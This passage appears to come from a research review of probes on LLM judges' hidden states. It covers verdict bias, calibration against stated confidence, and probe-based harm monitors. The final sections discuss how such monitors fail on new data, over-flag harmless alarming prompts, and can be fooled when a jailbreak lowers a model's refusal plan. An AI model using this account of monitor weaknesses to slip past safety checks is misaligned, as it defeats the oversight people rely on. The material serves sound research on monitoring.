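The averaged verdict is a fairer baseline because it takes two runs per pair, like the probe, and needs no labels. The lens probe's average gain shrinks to 7 points against this baseline, and nearly all of it comes from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. The gain is about 5 points on the easy RewardBench pairs, about 4 on MT-Bench, and about 1 on Chatbot Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF. The probe does slightly worse than the averaged verdict on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF.

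Reading hidden states also changes which judge looks best. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the judge with the most accurate verdicts did not have the most accurate probe. The weakest quarter of judges gained most from probing. Their accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, which halved the gap between them and the strongest quarter.

### Probes trained without the benchmark's labels

The objection about labels applies less to earlier experiments by Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. The researchers gave the model each comparison twice, once ending with "Choice 1" as the better text and once with "Choice 2", and subtracted one hidden state from the other, which cancels most of what the two inputs share. They then found the direction along which these differences vary most. This step requires no labels,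 although something must still determine which end of the direction means "better".

These unsupervised probes agreed with the reference labels more often than the models' outputs did, even when the outputs were averaged over both orders. This held for every model tested except the smallest Qwen model, across four families and sizes from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. The six datasets covered summary quality, story quality and common-sense reasoning. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 labeled examples did better still, and in the Gemma 2 family they outperformed models fine-tuned on the same examples. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes when labels are plentiful.

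Maiya and colleagues also tested probes on LLMBar, but trained them only on ordinary pairs, so the probes had no adversarial labels from which to learn that the shorter answer usually wins. Both the probes and the outputs were less accurate on the adversarial pairs, but the probes lost less accuracy on all but one subset. This result supports the existence of a gap, although it doesn't measure how much the probes rely on surface cues.

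*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that small language models wrote weak evaluations, but probes on the models' hidden states could still assess answers on reasoning benchmarks well.

### Predicting where a probe will help

The lens probe tends to gain more over the verdict on benchmarks with higher length-only accuracy, shown in the table's length column. Across the eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two is 0.90, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Only about 0.5% of all possible orderings would give a correlation this strong. The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out, and length-only accuracy from one run predicts the gains in a second run with a correlation of 0.95. Across all 400 combinations of judge and benchmark, 10 more points of length-only accuracy go with about 5 more points of gain.

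Mukherjee and Sitaram propose a test to run before training a probe. An operator labels a small sample and checks how well length alone predicts the labels. If length's accuracy is below roughly 75%, averaging the verdict over both orders is enough. They call the threshold a rule of thumb that users should recheck on new data.

The two benchmarks with the largest gains present a problem, because the length-only classifier also does very well on them. On RewardBench 2 it scores 96%, against 84.0% and 90.7% for the two probes. On LLMBar it beats the lens probe but not the hidden-state probe. The researchers reply that this is expected where length predicts the label, and that such a classifier would make a poor judge because it needs labels from the benchmark it scores and drops to 52% on JudgeBench, where length is almost unrelated to quality. The probe keeps an advantage after they remove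 surface cues.

The accuracy left after the surface controls is the only evidence here that the probe draws on a better judgment than the verdict. The probe also learns from the benchmark's labels, and it reaches just 54.0% on JudgeBench. A probe trained on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 did 29 points worse than the verdict, which put it below chance. That would happen if the probe had learned a cue that points the other way on the new benchmark. The correlation of 0.90 doesn't rule out such a cue, since a probe that learned only length would also gain most where length predicts the label. An operator can therefore use the diagnostic to predict where a trained probe will beat the verdict, but not to determine whether the probe draws on a better judgment.

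### Scoring one answer at a time

If surface cues cause the gap by tipping comparisons between two answers, there should be no gap when a judge scores a single answer against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this prediction on two sets of human ratings in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, with 80 scores each. They measured how well three readings of each judge correlated with the human scores:

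| Reading | Samiksha (50 judges) | Pariksha (44 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Score the judge gave | −0.006 | 0.013 |
| Best earlier layer | −0.005 | 0.003 |
| Probe | 0.017 | −0.053 |

As predicted, the internal readings did no better than the output, but this is weak support for the proposed explanation. Every correlation is practically zero, including those of the judges' own scores. The judges showed no detectable ability to do the task, so there may have been nothing for a probe to recover, with or without surface cues. Eighty examples are also few for training a probe.

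Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found the opposite on single answers. Their method, LAGER, applies the logit lens to every layer to get logits for the possible scores, takes a weighted sum over layers and converts the result into probabilities. Its final score is the expected value,

$$s^* = \sum_s s \cdot P(s), \qquad P = \text{softmax}\left(\sum_\ell w_\ell z_\ell\right)$$

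where $z_\ell$ holds the score logits at layer $\ell$. If scores of 6, 7 and 8 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the judge would write "7", but the expected score is 7.1. Small differences like this let the method rank answers that would otherwise tie.

The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores on three English benchmarks. The weights are either equal for all layers or tuned once per model on a small labeled set.

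| Judge | Written score | Expected score, last layer | All layers, equal weights | All layers, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

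Weighting the layers equally uses no labels, yet it beats the last layer's expected score for five of the six judges, so labels cannot explain the improvement. But much of the improvement disappears when judges reason before scoring. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the tuned method improved on the expected score by about 0.09 without reasoning and by 0.02 with it.

Mukherjee and Sitaram see no contradiction between Lai and colleagues' result and their own null result, and point to differences in the task, the data and the method. Some of these differences apply only to the experiments on paired answers, so they can't explain the null result, which comes from ordinary single answers, as Lai and colleagues' result does. A simpler explanation is that the judges in Lai and colleagues' study could already score the answers to some extent, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.52, so there was a signal to improve.

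Both teams' results fit a broader account in which internal readings help wherever the output loses information. Surface cues are one cause of that loss, and coarse scores are another. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 judges to rate answers one at a time. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave the preferred answer a higher rating in 50.1% of pairs and an equal or higher one in 92.6%, so more than 40% of pairs were ties.

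The output probabilities were often enough to fix this. Across ten benchmarks of paired answers, Phi-4 chose correctly 74% of the time with written scores from 1 to 10, 80% with expected scores, and 79% to 80% with a probe. The probe was more useful for judges whose output probabilities were poor. For Qwen3-14B, expected scores reached only 64%, but a probe reached 78%. On individual ratings, Phi-4's probe correlated less closely with reference scores (0.46 or 0.47, depending on the training data) than its written scores did (0.59). Girrbach and colleagues suspect that their training method pushed the probe's scores toward the extremes.

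### Where in the model the verdict takes shape

The logit lens shows what the output weights could decode at each layer, but not what later layers do with it. Activation patching tests this directly by replacing a hidden state with its counterpart from a run on a different input. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used it on safety verdicts, and Mukherjee and Sitaram used it on 41 judges that compare two answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram took the replacement from a run with the two answers swapped, at the token where the judge gives its verdict. They tried ten depths and recorded the earliest at which the replacement changed the verdict for most of 8 to 12 pairs. The median was 58% of the way through the model, while the logit lens first showed the final verdict at a median depth of 91%. Patching changed the verdict at an earlier depth than the lens could decode it in 34 of the 39 judges with both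 measurements.

The middle layers thus contain information that later layers can turn into a verdict, even though the output weights cannot yet decode it. The depths are approximate because the grid was coarse and there were few pairs. The logit lens can also detect the verdict late because of its own biases, which the tuned lens reduces with a learned adjustment at each layer. On easy pairs, however, both lenses decoded the verdict at the same depth.

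These measurements locate the judge's own verdict, whether right or wrong. The results on LLMBar don't support the idea that a judge reaches the right verdict in its middle layers and later layers overwrite it. The logit lens gave the wrong verdict at every depth, and averaging its scores over all layers gave an accuracy of 46.1%. The depth at which patching changed a judge's verdict also had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a probe improved on that verdict. The signal that agrees with people seems to lie in directions that only weakly affect the verdict, much like the tool-use signal in guards, so finding it requires training a probe.

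### Pathways for position and length bias

The interventions were better at locating the judges' biases. Each attention block consists of several heads that gather information separately. Switching off the few heads most responsible for position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. When the researchers selected the heads on one benchmark, switching them off also reduced the bias by 51% on others.

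The judge model's length bias corresponds to a direction in its hidden state. Removing that direction changed the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11, turning a preference for longer answers into a slight preference for shorter ones, but agreement with human labels stayed the same. If the model had formed correct judgments and length bias had merely overridden them, removing the bias should have improved its verdicts.

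*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives independent evidence that a few directions in a judge model's hidden states carry such biases. Shifting the hidden states along these directions biased the scores of clean inputs and restored fair scores on biased ones, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

Finding these pathways requires interventions, such as switching components off. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, estimates each component's importance from what it adds directly to the verdict's logits. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a correlation of only 0.31 between its rankings and the effects of switching components off. Direct attribution ranked layer 30 as the most important, while the interventions identified layer 18. About 82% of the biased effect passed through later components before reaching the output, and direct attribution doesn't measure such indirect effects.

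The required answer format can also change a judge model's verdict. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traced the components that produce ratings and yes-or-no answers in five models. It found that both formats share a set of components in the middle and later layers, which the paper calls the latent evaluator, and that each format also has its own components near the output.

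Feldhus and colleagues then saved the shared components' activations from a run that should end in a rating of 5, and inserted them into a run that would normally end in "No" or another negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this produced the positive label in at least 99% of pairs on four of five tasks, but across all models it did so in more than half of the pairs for only 7 of 24 combinations of model and task. They attribute the failures to the components that convert a judgment into a label. They acknowledge that the shared activations might instead differ between formats in those cases, though other tests point to the conversion. Their account is meant to explain why a judge contradicts itself, and a consistent internal evaluation could still disagree with people.

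### Probes against prompting, resampling and fine-tuning

For someone who has labels and wants better verdicts, a probe competes with other ways to improve a judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram gave six judges 256 labels on each of four benchmarks and compared average accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single verdict | 56.8% |
| Majority of five sampled verdicts | 58.1% |
| Verdict averaged over both orders | 60.0% |
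| Prompt to ignore length and position | 61.7% |
| Lens probe | 68.2% |

The probe beat these methods by 17 to 21 points on LLMBar and RewardBench 2 but trailed them by 1 to 5 points on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena. Sampling more verdicts helps little on LLMBar because a judge with a consistent bias repeats the same mistake. The probe also used labels that the other methods did not, so the comparison favors it.

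The researchers fine-tuned all 23.6 billion parameters of Mistral-Small-24B on 3,349 labels and tested it on 590 new pairs. The fine-tuned judge reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for the original judge and 75.3% for a lens probe with 41 parameters. Fine-tuning mainly taught the judge to answer in the required format, and it lowered accuracy on the safety pairs from 71.6% to 56.9%. The researchers used default training settings and caution that a better-tuned run might avoid this loss.

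LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, beat the probe. With 256 labels, four judges averaged 55.0% accuracy with their original verdicts, 63.4% with a probe and 72.4% after LoRA. On LLMBar, the figures were 43.7%, 77.4% and 88.1%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the probe lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 59.2%, while LoRA raised it to 75.3%. A few hundred labels can therefore train a judge to give better verdicts itself. The probe's advantages are that it leaves the judge unchanged and takes up only 164 bytes.

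### Abstaining and labeling training data

A judge could also pass its least certain cases to a person. To compare ways of choosing those cases, the researchers sorted the verdicts by confidence, measured accuracy on the most confident share, and averaged the results over all possible shares. With the judges' own output scores, this average was 43.1% on LLMBar, below their overall accuracy of 45.6%, so their more confident verdicts were slightly less accurate than the rest. Using the probe for both the verdict and the confidence raised the average to 82.2%. About 30 of the 39 points gained come from the probe's higher accuracy, and the rest from choosing better which cases to keep. The probe's advantage was 18 points on RewardBench 2, but the output scores did slightly better on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF.

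The last test was whether a probe's labels produce better training data. The researchers labeled the same pairs of answers three times, using a judge's verdicts, its probe and human preferences. They then trained small models on each set of labels using direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. They measured how often each trained model favored the answer people preferred in new pairs.

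On LLMBar, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 46.3% with verdict labels, 78.7% with probe labels and 82.5% with human labels. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 62.5%, 77.5% and 86.3%, respectively. On RewardBench 2, where verdict labels already gave more than 90%, probe labels added 1 to 3 points.

The LLMBar test set had only 80 pairs and came from the same benchmark as the training pairs. Always choosing the shorter answer is right about 80% of the time there, so a model could have reached 78.7% by learning only that rule from the probe's labels. The researchers did not repeat this test with labels from a probe trained without surface cues.

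## Are probes better calibrated than the confidence a model states?

Judge models often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Radharapu and colleagues trained probes to estimate the chance that a judge's verdict is right, and compared these estimates with the confidence the judges stated. The probes were better calibrated on three benchmarks but, for most judges, worse on a fourth, easier one. Much of their advantage probably comes from being trained on thousands of labeled verdicts, which were not used to produce the stated confidence.

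### Probes on eight judges

All eight judges reason in writing before they give a verdict. Three are general-purpose models: Llama with 8 billion parameters, Llama with 70 billion, and Qwen with 32 billion. Three more, called J1, are versions of these models that their developers fine-tuned for judging. The last two, Llama Scout and GPT-OSS-20B, use only part of their weights for each token.

Each probe reads the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. To train it, the researchers marked 4,000 of the judge's verdicts as right or wrong and minimized the Brier score. Half of the verdicts came from PPE Preference, where the label is the answer that people preferred. The other half came from PPE Correctness, which covers knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction following. The researchers told each judge to mention any doubts in its reasoning,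 so some of what the probe measures also appears in the text.

The researchers compared the probe with three other sources of confidence. The first was a number from 0 to 100 that the judge stated with its verdict. The second was self-consistency, for which they ran the judge ten times and took the share of runs that agreed with the verdict. The third was majority voting, which worked the same way but also replaced the verdict with the most common one.

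Their main measure is the Kuiper statistic, in a version that weights each of the $n$ verdicts by its confidence:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} S_j\,(R_j - S_j), \qquad \text{Kuiper} = \max_k C_k - \min_k C_k$$

Here $S_j$ is the confidence in verdict $j$, counting from the least confident, $R_j$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the running total starts at $C_0 = 0$. For example, if four verdicts have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the first and last are right, the terms are 0.24, −0.49, −0.64 and 0.09. Divided by four, the total rises from 0 to 0.06, falls to −0.22 and ends at −0.20, so the statistic is 0.28. A long fall means the judge is overconfident in that range, and a long rise means it is underconfident. Multiplying by $S_j$ gives more weight to errors at high confidence, which matter more because a system would accept those verdicts without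 review.

For Llama 70B on PPE Correctness, the statistic was 0.017 for the probe, 0.135 for stated confidence and 0.211 for self-consistency. The table compares the probe with stated confidence for all eight judges. Training did not use JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Judge | PPE Correctness: stated | Probe | JudgeBench: stated | Probe | RewardBench: stated | Probe | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
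| Llama 8B | 0.182 | 0.047 | 0.205 | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.120 | 74% |
| Llama 70B | 0.135 | 0.017 | 0.152 | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.065 | 89% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.020 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.023 | 0.092 | 94% |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.274 | 0.122 | 0.009 | 0.166 | 84% |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.076 | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.075 | 0.067 | 0.128 | 94% |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.111 | 94% |
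| Llama Scout | 0.193 | 0.064 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.074 | 0.068 | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.146 | 0.069 | 0.128 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.140 | 92% |

On PPE Preference, the probe beat stated confidence for every judge, but majority voting beat the probe for the two Qwen judges. Voting takes ten runs of the judge, while the probe and stated confidence each take one, so the probe saves computation only relative to the sampling methods.

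### Why the order reverses on RewardBench

Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to benchmark difficulty. The judges were right 86% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 67% on JudgeBench and 63% on PPE Preference. A judge whose stated confidence is always near certainty looks well calibrated on a benchmark where it is nearly always right. The probe's confidence estimates are lower, and on an easy benchmark they are too low.

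GPT-OSS-20B shows the same pattern within PPE Correctness. On math, where it was right 95% of the time, its stated confidence had a Kuiper statistic of 0.009, compared with 0.065 for the probe. On coding, where it was right 53% of the time, its stated confidence scored 0.355 and the probe 0.047. If it was overconfident throughout, its ECE on coding implies an average stated confidence of about 0.90, almost as high as on math. Llama Scout also fits the explanation. It was right only 62% of the time on RewardBench, and it is the only judge whose probe had a lower Kuiper statistic than its stated confidence on that benchmark. Llama 8B fits less well, because its stated confidence was well calibrated even though its accuracy was only 74%.

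The probe's low confidence may reflect little more than how often the judge was right in its training data. J1 Llama 8B was right on about 60% of the PPE verdicts and 84% of those on RewardBench. Assigning a confidence of 0.60 to every verdict would give an ECE of about 0.24 on RewardBench, not far above the probe's 0.19. On the two PPE sets, it would give an ECE close to zero, lower than the probe's 0.07.

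The probe is only slightly better than stated confidence at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones, which, unlike a low ECE, requires information about individual verdicts. On JudgeBench, the probe had a higher AUROC for six of the seven judges tested, but in five of those cases the difference was less than 0.02. For Llama 70B, the probe scored 0.581 and stated confidence 0.580. The two signals identify doubtful verdicts about equally well and differ mainly in the confidence values they assign.

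Those numbers also depend on the loss used to train the probe. When the researchers replaced the Brier score with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the Kuiper statistic for Llama 70B fell from 0.117 to 0.037 on RewardBench but rose from 0.055 to 0.190 on JudgeBench. We would expect this if the cross-entropy probe gave higher outputs everywhere.

The probe's caution can still be useful, because the verdicts it gave high confidence were fewer but more often right than those with high stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that this suits medical or legal uses, where a confident error is especially harmful.

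### Equal access to labels

The researchers gave none of the rival methods the 4,000 labels. They tuned the prompt for stated confidence, and the number of runs and the sampling temperature for the other two methods, but they did not fit a curve from any of these scores to actual accuracy. Their calibration results also omit token probabilities, which appear only in the ranking test, where the AUROC of the simplest version ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. That test also includes temperature-scaled probabilities, but scaling hardly changes the order of scores, so a ranking test cannot show how scaling affects calibration.

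The simplest way to give an output the benefit of labels is Platt scaling, which passes the raw score $s$ through a logistic curve:

$$p = \sigma(a s + b)$$

Fitting $a$ and $b$ requires a set of answers marked right or wrong. With $a = 4$ and $b = -2.8$, a stated confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.69, and 0.6 becomes 0.40. Temperature scaling, used earlier on guards, has the multiplier $a$ but not the constant $b$.

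Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, applied it to both probes and outputs. They wanted to decide when to trust a model and when to trust human raters on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. They compared six estimates of whether Qwen3.5-9B's answer was right. Two were probes on the last token of the answer, one linear and one a small network with two hidden layers. The other four used only the model's outputs.

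| Signal | ECE, raw | ECE, scaled | Brier, raw | Brier, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Agreement of sampled answers | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| "Computed confidence" | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |

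Scaling reduced the linear probe's Brier score lead over the best output-based signal from 0.024 to 0.003, and its lead over stated confidence from 0.037 to 0.014. It also reversed the order on ECE, where all four output-based signals then did better than both probes. Entropy improved most, probably because it is high when the model is unsure, so the raw score runs opposite to confidence and a negative $a$ corrects it.

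The low ECEs in the table were calculated on several datasets pooled together, which can hide miscalibration within each one. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on one dataset and 50% of the time on another of the same size. Reporting 70% confidence for every answer gives an ECE of zero on the combined data but 0.20 on each dataset alone. Shi and colleagues found a similar gap for the output-based signals of three commercial models. Scaling reduced their pooled ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within single datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. An operator with only one kind of task would see the higher figures.

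Calibration also did not guarantee good decisions. Shi and colleagues sent each question to either Qwen3.5-9B or the human raters, depending on which had the higher confidence. With the scaled two-layer probe, the model's confidence was lower than the humans' on every question in two datasets, so the humans got all of those questions and the model contributed nothing. No method tested on this model consistently beat whichever of the two was better alone.

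Rescaling cannot help an output that ranks verdicts badly. Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, compared rankings on two judging tasks, with judges based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. These judges give their verdict as a single token, so its probability is available as a baseline. VERA takes the average hidden state of the judge's correct verdicts and subtracts that of its wrong ones, separately for each possible verdict $c$:

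$$v_c = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{verdict } c,\ \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{verdict } c,\ \text{wrong}]$$

The score for a new verdict is the cosine between its hidden state and the direction computed for that answer. Each answer has its own direction because accuracy can differ between answers. If a judge is right in 80% of cases when it answers A and 40% when it answers B, a direction computed from all verdicts together would partly separate A from B rather than correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

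VERA had a higher AUROC than both stated confidence and token probability in all four combinations of task and judge, but AUROC measures only ranking, not calibration. VERA's score is a cosine, and converting it to a probability takes a further step fitted to labels. VERA also learns from labels separately for each verdict. The closest comparison would be token probability rescaled separately for each verdict, which can change the ranking across verdicts.

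### Stated and internal confidence in a forecasting model

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model whose stated confidence ranks its answers as well as a probe does. The model answers questions about events, such as where a court hearing will be held, usually with a few news articles to draw on. It writes out its reasoning, a short answer and the probability that the answer is right. Over repeated runs, it was right about 37% of the time, but its stated probability was about 50%.

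The researchers trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. On 3,020 test answers, the best probe and stated confidence were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was too high above 0.5. Answers with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

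Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's stated confidence distorts a well-calibrated internal signal. Since the probe and the stated confidence rank answers equally well, the results also fit a simpler explanation: the researchers trained the probe on labels but left the stated confidence unadjusted. A curve fitted to the same labels could change a stated 0.93 to 0.70 and a stated 0.75 to 0.44.

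They did fit such curves in a second experiment, on competition math, using isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls. One model was a version of Qwen3-8B rewarded in training for accurate stated confidence as well as correct answers. Its recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, better than the probe's 0.143, although the probe still ranked answers better than the best output-based signal (AUROC 0.929 against 0.865). For Qwen3-8B without this training, the probe did better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270 for the best output-based signal, even after that signal was recalibrated.

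Forecasts by two general-purpose models gave clearer evidence that a probe can contain information missing from stated confidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.691 and a probe had 0.783. The probe also had a lower ECE, at 0.102 compared with 0.255. After the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning already contained a stated probability, the probe still led by 0.110 in AUROC. Rescaling the stated confidence without changing its order could not close that gap, because it would leave the AUROC unchanged. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the ECE was 0.287 for stated confidence and 0.054 for the probe, but the probe's lead in AUROC could not be distinguished from zero once the researchers had removed cases with a draft answer in the reasoning.

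Probe confidence and stated confidence both seem to form early. Probes that read only the end of the question reached an AUROC of about 0.76 in the 8-billion-parameter forecaster. A 32-billion-parameter version stated nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the main test questions.

The researchers also describe their probe as a lie detector for written reasoning. They removed one news article at a time from the input and found 460 cases in which this changed the stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of them, the reasoning changed no more than it does between runs on the same input. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these 107 cases. But the researchers had selected only cases in which the stated probability moved, so anyone could detect the article's influence without a probe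 by running the model with and without it, although the reasoning alone would not reveal it.

### How the design of a probe affects its calibration

Two probes on the same model can rank answers equally well and differ widely in calibration. Sarfati and colleagues compared three ways to combine the hidden states of many tokens into one input for the probe. Mean pooling averages them. Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight. Covariance pooling records which features of the hidden states tend to be strong at the same tokens. If $X$ has one row for each of $N$ tokens, the last two are

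$$\phi_{\text{attn}} = X^\top \text{softmax}(Xq), \qquad \phi_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top (XR)$$

where training sets the vector $q$ and the matrices $L$ and $R$. In the 8-billion-parameter forecaster, attention probes ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them equally well and were much better calibrated, so the researchers used one of these for their main comparison.

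The kind of probe can matter even more. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained four kinds on the hidden states of five open-weight models, using 600 labeled answers per subject area. The table compares the probes' average ECE after the models had answered with that of the models' stated confidence.

| Source of confidence | Factual questions | Logic | Math |
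|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Logistic regression | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Ridge regression | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Network with one layer | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Network with two layers | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The two networks were worse calibrated than the models' own statements in every area. Kale attributes this to overfitting, in which a flexible classifier can fit a few hundred examples almost perfectly and then give extreme probabilities to new ones. But deeper probes are not always worse calibrated, since Shi and colleagues' two-layer probe had a lower ECE than their linear one.

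No loss function is always best, either. Ridge regression, which minimizes squared error, was worse here than logistic regression, which minimizes cross-entropy. Radharapu and colleagues' probe also minimizes squared error, and in their experiments that loss did better everywhere except on RewardBench. Calibration also depends on the layer. For Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, a probe applied after the answer had an ECE of 0.09 at layer 16 and 0.18 at layer 32, the last layer.

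Kale's sampling gives the probes an advantage over stated confidence. Kale balanced each dataset so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of it. Suppose a model is right on 90% of a set of easy math problems and states 90% confidence. After balancing, it is right on at most 65% of the remaining problems, so it looks overconfident even though its stated confidence was accurate for the full set. The probes trained on balanced data, so they could learn the new rate.

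The calibration of stated confidence also varies considerably between models. The stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose hidden states are not public, had an ECE of 0.08 on factual questions. The best probes on the open-weight models averaged 0.10.

A probe is better calibrated when applied after the answer than before it, but waiting for the answer more than doubles the computation. Kale therefore trained another probe on the hidden state before the answer to predict the late probe's output. On factual questions, this new probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.133, compared with 0.161 for an ordinary early probe and 0.104 for the late one.

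### Calibration on new data

A probe trained on one set of examples can give poorly calibrated probabilities on another, even if it still ranks the examples well. In Kale's experiments, early probes trained on 500 examples had an average ECE of 0.23 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.31 on a different dataset in the same subject area. The models' stated confidence before answering averaged about 0.35, so the probes lost much of their advantage on the different dataset. Kale's distilled probes did somewhat better on new datasets, at 0.27, but showed no reliable gain when the subject changed, for example from factual questions to math. The forecasting probe's ECE also rose, from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports questions and to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, but it stayed below that of stated confidence on both.

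The effect on a safety filter can be severe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes to detect harmful requests in four base models (models without chat training) with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He trained them on the 450 prompts of XSTest, which pairs harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, with harmful ones in similar words. He then tested the probes on 2,474 prompts from other sources, including OR-Bench, which contains harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming.

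At the default probability threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming, which a filter with this threshold would block.

Setting the threshold on known data did not solve the problem. Tsatsos chose the value that catches 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. On OR-Bench, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts, because the probes gave them lower scores. Overfitting may be part of the cause. A probe with thousands of weights can give inflated scores to the 450 prompts it was trained on, and a threshold based on those scores would be too high for any new prompt. The probes also ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones less reliably on OR-Bench, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84 compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on held-out XSTest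 prompts, so moving the threshold can fix only part of the problem.

Replacing the model is another source of error. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its model, a chat version and a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03. The threshold transferred less well. In the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of the harmless but alarming prompts, up from 29–42%. An operator who updates a model may therefore be able to keep the probe, but still needs new labeled examples, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, to reset its threshold.

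## Do probes read the model's judgment or cues in the text?

Tsatsos's probes flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming, as they would if they had learned to detect alarming words. A probe on a chat model can also detect that the model is about to refuse. In either case, the probe could do well on a benchmark without detecting any judgment of harm in the hidden states.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested both explanations on 15 chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared text-only classifiers and the models' own refusals with 38 probes, each a different combination of method, training set and token position. Their study is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that chat models represent harm more reliably than they act on it.

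### Judgment and plan

The study builds on Latent Guard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025. Latent Guard compares a prompt's hidden states with the average states of harmful and harmless prompts. Zhao and colleagues reported that chat models represent harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and refusal at the last token before the reply. A few fixed formatting tokens separate the two positions. If so, a probe at the end of the request could catch harmful prompts that the model goes on to answer.

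Mishra and colleagues write a probe's score for a prompt $x$ as a mixture:

$$s(x) = a\,J(x) + b\,P(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the model's judgment of the request, based on features such as its topic and the act it asks for. $P$ is the plan, which rises with the probability that the model will refuse, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A probe with a large $b$ is a poor check on the model because a jailbreak that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the probe's score, and a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses gets a high score.

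Ordinary benchmarks cannot separate the two parts. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so judgment and plan both predict the label. The researchers therefore turned to prompts that one model refuses and another answers. For models A and B, they computed

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

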